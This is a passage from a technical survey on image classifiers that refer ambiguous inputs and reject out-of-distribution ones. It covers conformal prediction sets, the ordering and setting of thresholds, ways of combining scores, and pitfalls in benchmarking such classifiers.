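With 1,000 photographs of faces, 50 of them of people who appear only once, the p-value is 51/1,001, or about 0.05. A sharper version counts only those of the 50 whose features suggest a new class no more strongly than the new photograph's features do. If there are 9, the p-value is 10/1,001, or about 0.01. The set includes the joker, the label for a new class, unless this p-value is at or below a chosen level. A second test can remove all the known labels and leave only the joker.

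Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, aiming for prediction sets that included the right answer 80% of the time. The method met that target with every amount of labelled data they tried, while standard sets fell short when there were few labelled photographs and many people were new. Because the method divides its permitted error between several tests, its sets can be larger than necessary when no new classes appear.

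The joker suits problems with many rare classes, where new classes keep arriving from the same source as the old ones. It does not suit a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a screwdriver. With 1,000 labelled photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs, no label appears only once, so the p-value for a new class is 1/2,001 for every photograph. If the test allows an error rate of even 0.1%, the prediction set will never include the joker.

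## Setting the thresholds and combining the scores

To turn an ambiguity score and an unfamiliarity score into decisions, a builder can give each score its own threshold and apply the tests one after the other. The builder can also merge the scores into a single number, which is simpler but can hide why an input was rejected.

### The order of the tests

Two tests can sort inputs into three groups in three orders, which Frélicot and Mascarilla, in *Stratégies de rejet en classification supervisée*, compare. For every class, they give each input a typicality score from 0 to 1, such as the distance-based score a / (a + D²) described earlier. In their simplest versions, the orders are:

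- **Accept first:** reject the input as unfamiliar if its highest score is too low, then choose between one label and several.
- **Reject first:** give a single label if exactly one class scores high, then sort the remaining inputs into unfamiliar and ambiguous.
- **Mixture first:** treat the input as ambiguous if its second-highest score is high, then choose between a single label and rejection as unfamiliar.

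All three orders give the same answers if every test uses the same threshold, but not if the thresholds differ. Suppose an input needs a score of 0.5 to count as familiar, but a class needs only 0.3 to appear on a shortlist. A fox that scores 0.4 for both cat and dog is unfamiliar under "accept first" and ambiguous under "mixture first". The order therefore decides which group an input is put in when it meets the conditions for both.

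Frélicot and Mascarilla call "accept first" the classical strategy and recommend it when a system must quickly spot abnormal inputs, such as readings from a failed sensor. They think the best order depends on the data and that "mixture first" suits classes that overlap heavily. But they illustrate the orders only with small artificial examples and do not compare error rates.

A stronger reason to test unfamiliarity first in a deep classifier is that softmax probabilities are unreliable far from the training data. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty uses this order for the same reason. Testing softmax ambiguity first would send some images of screwdrivers to a reviewer with the shortlist "cat or dog".

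Classes may also need separate cut-offs. If cats vary more than dogs, one cut-off for both may reject 8% of cats and 2% of dogs. Frélicot and Mascarilla point out that with separate cut-offs, the highest-scoring class can fail while a lower-scoring one passes. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5 for cats and 0.3 for dogs, an input that scores 0.45 for cat and 0.35 for dog passes only for dog. They suggest giving the label that passed, although a builder might reasonably prefer to refer such an input.

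### Following 10,000 inputs through both tests

A common choice is to set the unfamiliarity cut-off at the 95th percentile of scores on held-out ID inputs, so that about 5% of ID inputs fail the test. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, of which 8,000 are clear, 1,500 ambiguous and 500 OOD, and the test catches 70% of the OOD inputs and rejects the same share of clear inputs as of ambiguous ones.

The ambiguity test then runs on the remaining inputs. Suppose it flags 80% of the ambiguous ones, 5% of the clear ones and 50% of the OOD ones.

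| Result | Clear | Ambiguous | OOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected as unknown | 400 | 75 | 350 | 825 |
| Referred with a shortlist | 380 | 1,140 | 75 | 1,595 |
| Given a label | 7,220 | 285 | 75 | 7,580 |

The detector rejects 70% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Only 42% of the rejected inputs are OOD, because ID inputs are 19 times as common. Referrals are more accurate, with 71% of the referred inputs truly ambiguous. About 1% of the inputs that receive a label are OOD.

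A much smaller share of rejections is correct when OOD inputs are rarer. If only 50 of the 10,000 inputs are OOD, the test catches 35 of them and also rejects about 498 ID inputs, so about 7% of rejections are correct. A user who sees "This does not look like a cat or a dog" under fourteen pictures of cats and dogs for every picture of a screwdriver will soon ignore the message.

A stricter cut-off for rejecting inputs as unfamiliar reduces false alarms but misses more OOD inputs. Suppose a cut-off at the 99th percentile catches 45% of OOD inputs instead of 70%. With 500 OOD inputs, it rejects 225 of them and 95 ID inputs, so 70% of the rejected inputs are OOD. But the number of OOD inputs that get a label rises from 75 to about 138.

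The better cut-off depends on the share of OOD inputs. Suppose the classifier mislabels 2% of the clear inputs it accepts and half of the ambiguous ones. With the example costs given earlier for the three actions, the 99th percentile gives a lower cost if fewer than about 4% of inputs are OOD, and the 95th percentile does otherwise. The conventional 95th percentile is therefore a poor choice where OOD inputs are very rare.

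The assumption that clear and ambiguous inputs fail the first test equally often is probably too optimistic, because several detectors described earlier give false alarms mostly on ID inputs that are hard for the network to classify. If the same 475 false alarms included 300 ambiguous inputs instead of 75, 42% of rejections would still be correct, but a fifth of the ambiguous inputs would get the message meant for screwdrivers. The builder can check for this by looking at the held-out inputs that fail the first test.

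The ambiguity threshold needs a different method, because a held-out set normally records each input's class but not whether the input is ambiguous. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, Chow's rule gives a threshold based on how harmful an error is compared with a rejection. Otherwise, the builder can raise the required confidence until the error rate is low enough among the accepted held-out inputs, using only those that passed the first test. This controls errors on ID inputs only, since the held-out set contains no OOD inputs.

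### The best rule for a single kind of rejection

If the system treats all rejected inputs the same way, it needs only one decision, whether to accept. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for this case. Let p be the probability of the most likely class if the input is ID, and let g be how common the input is among OOD inputs divided by how common it is among ID inputs. The classifier should reject when

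(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p) + c_out × g > c_in.

Here c_in is the penalty for rejecting an ID input, c_out is the penalty for accepting an OOD input, and 1 − c_in − c_out is the penalty for a wrong label on an ID input. The constants also account for the share of OOD inputs. If c_out is 0, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add to 1, wrong labels on ID inputs carry no penalty and only g matters.

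The rule is a confidence threshold that rises with g, the evidence that the input is OOD. Suppose c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.4, so the penalty for a wrong label is 0.5. When g is 0, the classifier should accept an input if p is above 0.8. When g is 0.1, p has to exceed 0.88. When g is above 0.25, the classifier should reject the input whatever p is.

The earlier cost model of Franc and colleagues leads to the same kind of rule but shows the share of OOD inputs, π, explicitly. If a wrong label on an ID input costs 1, the classifier should accept when

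(1 − p) + (extra cost of labelling an OOD input) × π/(1 − π) × g < cost of rejecting an ID input.

The extra cost is relative to rejecting the OOD input. As in the three-action example, an input worth accepting when OOD inputs are rare can be worth rejecting when they are common.

A builder who cannot specify the costs can instead set limits on the shares of ID and OOD inputs the classifier accepts. One version of the model minimises errors among accepted ID inputs while requiring the classifier to accept at least a chosen share of ID inputs and at most a chosen share of OOD inputs. The best rule for this version also adds 1 − p to a multiple of g and does not depend on π.

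Another version limits the share of accepted inputs that are OOD, a share that does depend on π. If a classifier accepts 95% of ID inputs and 30% of OOD inputs, 98% of the inputs it accepts are ID when OOD inputs make up 5% of the total, but only 76% are ID when OOD inputs make up half.

Franc and colleagues tested the first version on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. They required the classifier to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. Confidence alone could not meet this requirement. With g alone, the classifier mislabeled 15.7% of the ID inputs it accepted, and the best combination of the two reduced this to 13.3%.

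### When confidence carries no information

Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which softmax confidence is useless for detecting an unknown class. Suppose foxes appear only after training. One photograph has a 45% chance of showing a cat, a 45% chance of showing a dog and a 10% chance of showing a fox. For a second photograph, the chances are 5%, 5% and 90%. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs rescales the cat and dog chances to sum to 1, so even a perfect one outputs (0.5, 0.5) for both photographs, and any confidence threshold accepts both or rejects both.

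Confidence can even be higher for an input that is more likely to belong to an unknown class. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, and two photographs each have a 30% chance of showing a cat. The first has a 20% chance of showing a dog and a 50% chance of showing a fox, so the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 0.6. The second has a 1% chance of showing a dog and a 69% chance of showing a fox, so its confidence is 0.97. A confidence threshold would reject the first photograph before the second, even though the second is more likely to show a fox.

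### Why in-distribution data alone are not enough

The best rule requires g, which depends on OOD inputs that the builder has not seen. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no learning method can come arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible combination of ID and OOD inputs, however much ID data it has, unless the method has only one possible rule for accepting inputs.

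For example, suppose that all the OOD inputs are foxes in one city and screwdrivers in another, while the cats and dogs are the same in both. If the classifier may reject 10% of ID inputs, it should reject the cats and dogs that look most like foxes in the first city. Rejecting them in the second city would be a waste, because no foxes appear there. The training photographs are the same for both cities, so a method that uses only them cannot choose correctly for both.

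The detectors in earlier sections can still be useful despite the proof, because each relies on an assumption about OOD inputs. A Mahalanobis detector, for instance, works if OOD inputs tend to lie far from the class averages in the network's features. Collecting more images of cats and dogs cannot confirm this assumption, so a builder has to test it on OOD inputs.

Franc and colleagues avoid some of the guesswork by adding unlabelled inputs collected while the classifier is in use. Their method, POSCOD, trains a second classifier to tell the ID training data from these inputs, much as BCOPS does for each class, and then corrects for the ID inputs among them.

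Suppose the training set and the mixture are the same size and half of the mixture is OOD. A kind of input that occurs only in ID data is then half as common in the mixture as in the training set, so the second classifier gives odds of 0.5 that such an input came from the mixture. For an input with odds of 9, subtracting the ID part and rescaling gives g = (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17. POSCOD also estimates the OOD share from the data, which works only if the OOD inputs don't themselves include a share of ordinary ID inputs.

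Franc and colleagues compared POSCOD with softmax confidence on ImageNet. Their metric averages, over all thresholds, the error rate on accepted ID images and the share of OOD images accepted, so lower scores are better. POSCOD scored 6.4% and softmax confidence 17.5% on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD collection. On photographs of textures, they scored 4.4% and 12.2%, respectively.

These are large gains, but the mixture contained the same kinds of OOD image as the test, and half of it was OOD. Tests by Narasimhan and colleagues show that unlabelled data help most when future OOD inputs resemble those in the mixture. They also trained a method on an unlabelled mixture, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. When the mixture's OOD images came from the test collection, the method beat the others compared in five out of seven tests. When they came from a different collection, it was best in only three out of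 ten, and a simpler combination that used no OOD images during training often did better.

### What merging the scores loses

Xia and Bouganis had already proposed a way to combine two scores without any OOD data. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), starts with softmax confidence p and adds a second score S computed from the features, such as the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector. S should be lower for OOD inputs than for ID ones. The combined score is

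C = −(1 − p) × (1 + exp(−b(S − a))),

and the classifier rejects inputs for which C is too low. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean of S on ID data, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. If an input's S is z standard deviations above the mean, the formula becomes

C = −(1 − p) × (1 + exp(−z − 3)).

For most ID inputs the last term is close to 0, so C ranks them almost exactly as softmax confidence would and keeps most of its ability to catch mistakes. When S falls far below its usual range, the exponential grows quickly and lowers C.

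The combined score no longer shows which of the two scores caused a rejection. In a network with many classes, an input with a confidence of 0.9 and an S five standard deviations below the mean gets a combined score of −0.1 × (1 + exp(2)), or about −0.84. An input with a confidence of 0.2 and an S at the mean gets −0.8 × (1 + exp(−3)), also about −0.84. The first is probably OOD and the second is probably ambiguous, but no threshold on C can separate them.

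This does no harm if the system rejects both in the same way. Otherwise, the builder can use C to decide whether to accept an input, then use S to decide how to handle a rejected one. This needs no extra computation because both scores are available before the formula merges them.

SIRC has another weakness because it multiplies its terms. If confidence is exactly 1, C is 0, its maximum, whatever the value of S. The best rule adds its two terms, so a large g can cause a rejection at any confidence. SIRC's weakness could matter in practice because ReLU networks can become almost certain far from the training data, and rounding can turn their confidence into exactly 1.

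Adding the scores is not always better, though. Xia and Bouganis argue that a weighted sum of confidence and a feature score must lose much of its ability to catch ID mistakes to detect more OOD inputs. This is compatible with the proofs because they concern the true ratio g, not a feature score. A feature score may rise steadily while g rises a thousandfold, so adding it to confidence gives the wrong trade-off.

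The experiments by Franc and colleagues fit this explanation. When they used the ratio learned by POSCOD as the second score on SSB-Hard, adding the scores gave 6.4% and SIRC gave 14.3%. With existing OOD scores, the best results they list are 17.4% for adding and 17.0% for SIRC. A builder with a good estimate of g should add the scores, but one with only an ordinary OOD score should try both methods.

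### Adding an "unknown" class

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, criticise the usual rule of rejecting everything beyond the 95th percentile. It ignores how easily the network can classify an input, and it treats an input just past the cut-off as certainly unknown. They replace it with a softmax that has one extra class for "unknown". Their method has four steps:

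1. Compute the unfamiliarity score for each held-out ID input and find the 95th percentile.
2. Change the labels of the inputs beyond it to "unknown".
3. Use these labels to learn a curve that converts the unfamiliarity score into a class sum for "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to this sum together with the sums for the known classes.

The method needs no OOD examples because it uses the most unusual 5% of ID inputs instead. The table shows invented class sums and the resulting probabilities.

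| Photograph | Sums (cat, dog, unknown) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | (5, 0.4, −2) | (0.99, 0.01, 0.00) |
| Blurred animal | (1, 1, −2) | (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) |
| Screwdriver | (5, 0.4, 7) | (0.12, 0.00, 0.88) |
| Slightly unusual sharp cat | (5, 0.4, 2) | (0.94, 0.01, 0.05) |
| Slightly unusual blurred animal | (1, 1, 2) | (0.21, 0.21, 0.58) |

A single softmax now produces the results in the first three rows, which are what a three-way sorter needs. The last two rows have the same unfamiliarity score, but the sharp cat keeps its label while the blurred animal becomes "unknown". Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz count this interaction as an advantage, and it is one if the only aim is to avoid wrong labels, but it can make a three-way sorter put ambiguous inputs in the wrong group. Conversely, a screwdriver with a high enough sum for "cat" will get that label even if its unfamiliarity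 score is beyond the old cut-off.

They compared the two rules on ImageNet with four unfamiliarity scores. The classifier makes an error if it rejects or mislabels an ID image, or accepts an OOD image. The table shows the error rates for two of the scores, before and after adding the "unknown" class.

| Test images | Distance to nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 27.4% → 27.1% | 34.1% → 33.6% |
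| Corrupted ImageNet | 72.7% → 73.7% | 77.1% → 77.3% |
| NINCO (near OOD) | 73.3% → 68.2% | 30.8% → 30.4% |
| iNaturalist (far OOD) | 58.5% → 51.1% | 16.5% → 14.3% |

Adding an "unknown" class usually helped on OOD images but slightly hurt results on corrupted images of known classes. It also made the probabilities more accurate in most tests. The choice of unfamiliarity score made far more difference. On NINCO, changing from nearest neighbours to the Mahalanobis distance reduced errors by more than 40 percentage points, while adding the "unknown" class reduced them by at most about 5.

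Part of that advantage comes from rejecting more images of every kind. With the Mahalanobis distance, the error rate was 24.9% on the half of the ImageNet validation images that Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz used to set the cut-off, but 34.1% on the other half. With the largest class sum as the score, the two rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The Mahalanobis cut-off must have rejected many more than 5% of the new images. A likely reason is that the same images were used to fit the distances and to set the cut-off. Held-out images are meant to prevent this mistake. A builder can detect this over-rejection by counting rejections on another set of ID images.

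The method learns the probability of "unknown" from a set in which exactly 5% of inputs carry that label, and all of those inputs are actually ID. A value of 0.88 therefore does not mean that 88% of such inputs will be OOD in use.

### How much a second score helps

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) keep the two scores and their thresholds separate. Their rule first rejects any input whose unfamiliarity score is too high, then rejects any remaining input whose softmax confidence is too low. They propose two measures of the result, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for "double scoring".

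DS-F1 is the highest F1 score over all possible pairs of thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly. DS-AURC adapts AURC to two scores. For each share of ID inputs accepted, it uses the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest error rate.

Adding a second score can never worsen the result on these measures. The possible pairs of thresholds include those in which one is so loose that it rejects nothing, which is the same as using the other score alone. The best pair must therefore do at least as well as the best single threshold, even if the second score is random noise. Li, Sha and colleagues prove this and present it as a guarantee, but it depends on finding the best thresholds on the test data, which nobody can do for future inputs.

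The size of the improvement is still informative. The table gives DS-AURC for softmax confidence alone and for softmax confidence combined with the best of the other scores tested.

| ID data and OOD type | Confidence alone | With the best second score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near OOD | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| ImageNet, near OOD | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
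| ImageNet, far OOD | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

A second score helps much more with far-OOD inputs, such as screwdrivers, than with near-OOD inputs, such as foxes. These figures are optimistic because each uses the best second score and thresholds for that test. When measured by DS-F1, the near-OOD gains almost disappear. On CIFAR-100, the best second score raised DS-F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 out of 100.

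Better training raised DS-F1 more than adding a second score did. Li, Sha and colleagues also propose SURE+, a training recipe that combines stronger distortions of the training images with methods that make training more stable. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax confidence alone, a network trained with SURE+ had a DS-F1 of 70.7 on near OOD and 61.4 on far OOD, while an ordinary network with a second score reached at most 67.7 and 59.2. A builder with time for only one improvement should probably start with the classifier's training.

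Li, Sha and colleagues tested thresholds that were chosen beforehand. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD inputs, then tested the network with handwritten digits instead. The second score came from ReAct, a detector that limits unusually large feature values. The table gives F1 out of 100.

| Scores used | Thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 | Thresholds fitted to the test set |
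|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores worked better than using either one alone in both columns. The first column is stronger evidence because the combination could have done worse there. But combining the scores gained only 1.1 points over the better single score, while choosing the thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD input lowered performance by 5.9 points. Either score alone, with well-chosen thresholds, would have outperformed the pair with thresholds transferred from the wrong kind of OOD input.

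The required confidence changed the most, from 0.927 on the CIFAR-10 photographs to 0.371 on the test set. CIFAR-10 photographs resemble CIFAR-100 ones, so ReAct probably missed many of them and the confidence threshold had to be strict to catch the rest. Digits are easier for ReAct to detect, so the threshold would not need to be nearly as strict for them. With the transferred thresholds, the classifier rejected ordinary images because the thresholds had been set to catch OOD inputs that were not in the test set.

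When a system responds differently to ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, its two thresholds can be set for separate purposes. The confidence threshold can be based on errors on held-out ID inputs, and the unfamiliarity threshold on the rate of false alarms that users will tolerate. Neither then depends on one collection of OOD images. The pair will not give the highest F1 on any particular test, but the builder will know what each threshold controls. Li, Sha and colleagues suggest instead generating many kinds of artificial images and using them to choose the thresholds, but they have not tested this.

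## Testing whether the three groups are really separated

Testing a three-way sorter requires clear, ambiguous and OOD inputs whose true group the tester knows. Standard test sets give the class of each ID image but not whether it is ambiguous, and most of their images are clear. The tester therefore has to find or make ambiguous inputs and choose suitable OOD inputs. None of the test inputs should come from the data used to train the network or set its thresholds.

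### Finding ambiguous inputs

The most direct evidence of ambiguity is disagreement between people. CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-ReaL provide labels from several people for images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and FERPlus provides ten votes on the emotion in each face photograph. The entropy of the vote shares measures how ambiguous an image is.

Three votes may be enough to decide whether to add a photograph to the training set, but a test set needs more. If people are equally likely to call an animal a cat or a dog, three of them will all agree 25% of the time, and ten will all agree only 0.2% of the time. With ten votes, a workable rule is to count an image as clear if at least nine agree, count it as ambiguous if two classes get at least three each, and leave out the rest. Under this rule, an animal that people are equally likely to call a cat or a dog counts as ambiguous 89% of the time, compared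 with about 1% for an animal that 95% of people would call a cat.

The voters should see the same image the network receives. If they see a large photograph and the network gets a tiny copy, they may all agree about an animal that is ambiguous in the copy. Voters may also disagree because they don't know the classes well, rather than because the image is ambiguous.

Another option is to make ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues built Ambiguous-MNIST, the ambiguous half of Dirty-MNIST, from ordinary handwritten digits:

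1. They used a network that compresses a digit into a short list of numbers and can rebuild the image from the list.
2. They mixed the lists for two different digits and rebuilt an image from the result. A 4 and a 9, for example, may give a shape that could be either.
3. They ran the images through an ensemble of digit classifiers, drew several labels for each image from the ensemble's probabilities, and discarded images on which the members disagreed too much, to remove junk.
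4. They selected images within each class to cover a wide range of entropy.

This produced 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines them with equal numbers of ordinary digits.

Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, describe the usual way to test with Dirty-MNIST. They train on clear and ambiguous digits and use pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. One AUROC measures how well the ambiguity score separates ambiguous digits from clear ones, and another measures how well the unfamiliarity score separates clothing from all the digits. They also plot one score against the other. Clear digits should gather near zero on both scores, ambiguous digits along the ambiguity axis and clothing along the unfamiliarity axis.

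The test is a useful first check, but it is easier than most real tasks. The third step removes images on which an ensemble disagrees, and many ensemble methods use that same disagreement to measure unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues trained new networks for their experiments, but these networks probably disagree about many of the same images. The test is also easier because half of the training digits are ambiguous. In most real collections, ambiguous images are much rarer, so they may look unfamiliar to a model too.

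### Why mistakes and altered images are poor substitutes

An ambiguity score can look worse than it is if the tester uses misclassified images in place of ambiguous ones to avoid collecting extra votes. Suppose a test set has 900 clear images, of which the classifier mislabels 2%, and 100 ambiguous images, of which it mislabels half. The 68 mistakes include 18 clear images and leave out 50 ambiguous ones. A perfect ambiguity score would therefore appear to miss 26% of the group it should detect and raise 50 false alarms.

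Some mistakes come from the mix of classes in the training data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied networks that classify retinal scans. Drusen, small deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. One network recognised 12% of the scans with drusen. Its wrong answers on these scans stayed the same under slight rotation, blur and similar changes as often as its other answers did. Correcting the outputs for the different class shares raised the networks' average recognition rate from 14% to 53%.

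Other mistakes seem to involve unusual images. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) proposes a score for catching confident mistakes, which systems accept without warning. The score measures how typical an image's features are of the predicted class, using directions in the features that hardly affect softmax confidence. It did at least as well as softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images.

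Adversarially altered images can be even less like ambiguous ones. When Kalita and Singh changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels to fool a network, using low softmax confidence to detect the altered images gave an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. The altered images usually had higher confidence than the originals, whereas an ambiguous image should have lower confidence than a clear one.

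### Choosing out-of-distribution inputs

A test for the cat-and-dog classifier should include near OOD inputs such as foxes, far OOD inputs such as screwdrivers, and likely faults such as a blank image from a broken camera. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used eight collections in four categories. The categories were near OOD, far OOD, "extreme" images such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained on photographs, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure. The category explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of detector or training method did.

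An overall average across out-of-distribution datasets depends heavily on which datasets the tester includes, and also on how they are weighted. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) found that weighting the near and far groups equally, instead of weighting each dataset equally, changed their CIFAR-100 results by more than one percentage point. Reporting near and far results separately is clearer.

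The tester also has to check the OOD images for known classes. Suppose cat is a known class and 5% of the photographs in an OOD collection have a cat in the background. A perfect detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID images will then appear to accept almost 5% of OOD images, and its AUROC cannot exceed about 0.975. A worse detector that rejects some of those cats may appear better. Checking only the images that one detector accepts would favour that detector, so the tester should check the whole collection or a random sample. Duplicates can also distort the results, and OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, supplies a version of TinyImageNet without them.

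Corrupted photographs of known classes should form a separate group in the test, because they still have a correct label and heavy blur can make them ambiguous. A test that counts them as OOD will penalise a method for classifying a badly blurred cat as ambiguous, which may be the right answer.

### Detectors that learn the test collection

Some detectors use OOD examples to choose a setting or train weights. Researchers usually test such a detector on other images from the same OOD collection, which checks that it has not merely memorised individual images. But a detector trained on half of a collection of screwdriver photographs may do well on the other half and still accept photographs of hamsters as in-distribution.

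Lee and Kang measured this by leaving out whole collections when fitting the detector. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet and 6 network designs trained on CIFAR-100. The table compares the AUROC from the usual test with the AUROC on a left-out collection.

| What the detector fits | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
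| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, chosen on a separate OOD collection | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Weights for 13 summaries, mostly of class distances | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all the features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from fitting all the features disappears on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the detector that scores best in the usual test does worse on a new collection than a detector that fits nothing.

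Overfitting from having too many weights explains little of this gap. Using a network with about 540,000 weights instead of 13, on the same 13 summaries, increased the gap by only 0.016. The gap depends much more on whether the detector can learn which known class the OOD images resemble. Suppose all the OOD images used for fitting are foxes that lie closer to dogs than to cats. A detector that receives the two class distances separately can learn this pattern, which will not help with an animal that lies closer to cats. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest prevents this by removing the information about which distance belongs to which class. In an ImageNet comparison of detectors with 13 inputs, the gap was 0.115 for unsorted distances and 0.023 for sorted ones.

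For a linear detector, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the gap:

gap = L × (1 − cos θ).

L is the distance from the average ID input to the average input in the OOD collection, measured in standard deviations. θ is the angle between the direction to this collection and the average direction to the other collections. If the directions match, the gap is 0. The 13 summaries had an average L of 1.61 and an average cos θ of 0.891, for a gap of about 0.18. Thirteen random combinations of the features had a larger gap, about 0.33, even though their average L was only 0.55, because their average cos θ was 0.403. These gaps are in standard deviations, not AUROC. The predicted and measured gaps had a correlation of 0.975.

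Tuning a single constant on a separate OOD collection did not inflate measured performance, so this common practice seems safe. A detector with more parameters to fit needs a stricter test. The builder leaves out each OOD collection in turn, fits the detector on the others and measures its performance on the one left out.

### A three-by-three table

The main result should be a table that compares each input's true group with the group the sorter gives it. The builder fixes both thresholds before the test. An invented result with 1,000 inputs in each group might be:

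| True group | Given a label | Referred as ambiguous | Rejected as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 930 | 40 | 30 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| OOD | 150 | 100 | 750 |

Each row shows what happens to one kind of input. The 200 ambiguous inputs that received a label suggest that the ambiguity threshold is too loose or the score too weak. The ambiguity test did not cause the 200 rejections as unknown, because those inputs failed the unfamiliarity test first. It also helps to count right and wrong labels separately and to give near and far OOD inputs separate rows.

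The columns also depend on how common each group is, so the builder should recalculate them for the mix of groups expected in use, as in the earlier example of 10,000 inputs.

The number of ambiguous test inputs limits how precise the table is. If the sorter rejects 20 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 29%. If it rejects 200 of 1,000, the range is about 18% to 23%.

A single AUROC for separating OOD inputs from all ID inputs can hide a failure to separate them from ambiguous ones, because it averages over the kinds of ID input, weighted by how common each is in the test. Suppose an unfamiliarity score separates OOD inputs from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but from ambiguous ones with an AUROC of only 0.5, which is no better than chance. If 5% of the ID test images are ambiguous, the overall AUROC is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.93. If half of them were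 ambiguous, it would be about 0.73.

Krumpl and colleagues report a similar breakdown for correctly and incorrectly classified in-distribution images. GRAM, one of the detectors in the table, uses feature statistics from many layers.

| Score | OOD against correctly classified ID | OOD against misclassified ID | Catching ID mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
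| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

GRAM distinguishes OOD inputs equally well from correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, and it is useless for detecting misclassifications. This makes it a promising unfamiliarity score to use alongside softmax confidence. But misclassified images are only a rough substitute for ambiguous ones, so a builder would still need to repeat the comparison with images that people found ambiguous.

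### Testing the network that will be used

A more accurate classifier does not necessarily detect OOD inputs better. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. Average OOD detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level, −0.08 above it and 0.04 overall. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

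Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images together and can compress the features, so that ID and OOD inputs overlap more. The best detector also depended on how the network was trained. The interaction between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either factor alone. Several popular detectors, including ReAct, did best or nearly best on the ordinary network and worse on many others, while GRAM was more consistent.

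The SURE+ results showed that improving the training can still be worthwhile. But it may weaken the unfamiliarity score, so the builder should repeat the whole test after retraining. The study covers only one network design, though a preliminary check on vision transformers, a newer design, gave similar results.

Medical studies also give reason not to choose a score from someone else's ranking. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt) compared nine confidence scores on six medical image collections and found that no advanced method consistently beat softmax confidence at catching mistakes. Kalita and Singh cite a large 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues, which tested medical classifiers under realistic changes in the data and found no score that was best in every setting.

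### Whether the two scores measure different things

The goal of "disentanglement" is to have one score that responds only to aleatoric uncertainty and another that responds only to epistemic uncertainty. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that learning one kind of uncertainty affected the other and that aleatoric estimates were unreliable on OOD inputs. Overall, ensembles were best at separating the two.

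Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods, twelve of which allow the entropy split described earlier for ensembles. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve, so an input that scored high on one part usually scored high on the other. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Mucsányi and colleagues also compared the scores with disagreement between human annotators on ImageNet photographs. Almost every method's score had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with that disagreement. The exception was the Mahalanobis detector, whose score was unrelated to it, as an unfamiliarity score should be. The Mahalanobis score also had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary network. They therefore suggest combining two specialised scores instead of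 splitting a single score.

The Mahalanobis detector also detected this benchmark's OOD inputs best, but those inputs were slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, and the builders had tuned the detector on the same kind of corruption. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger. That result resembles the inflation Lee and Kang measured and is weak evidence that the detector would recognise an unknown class.

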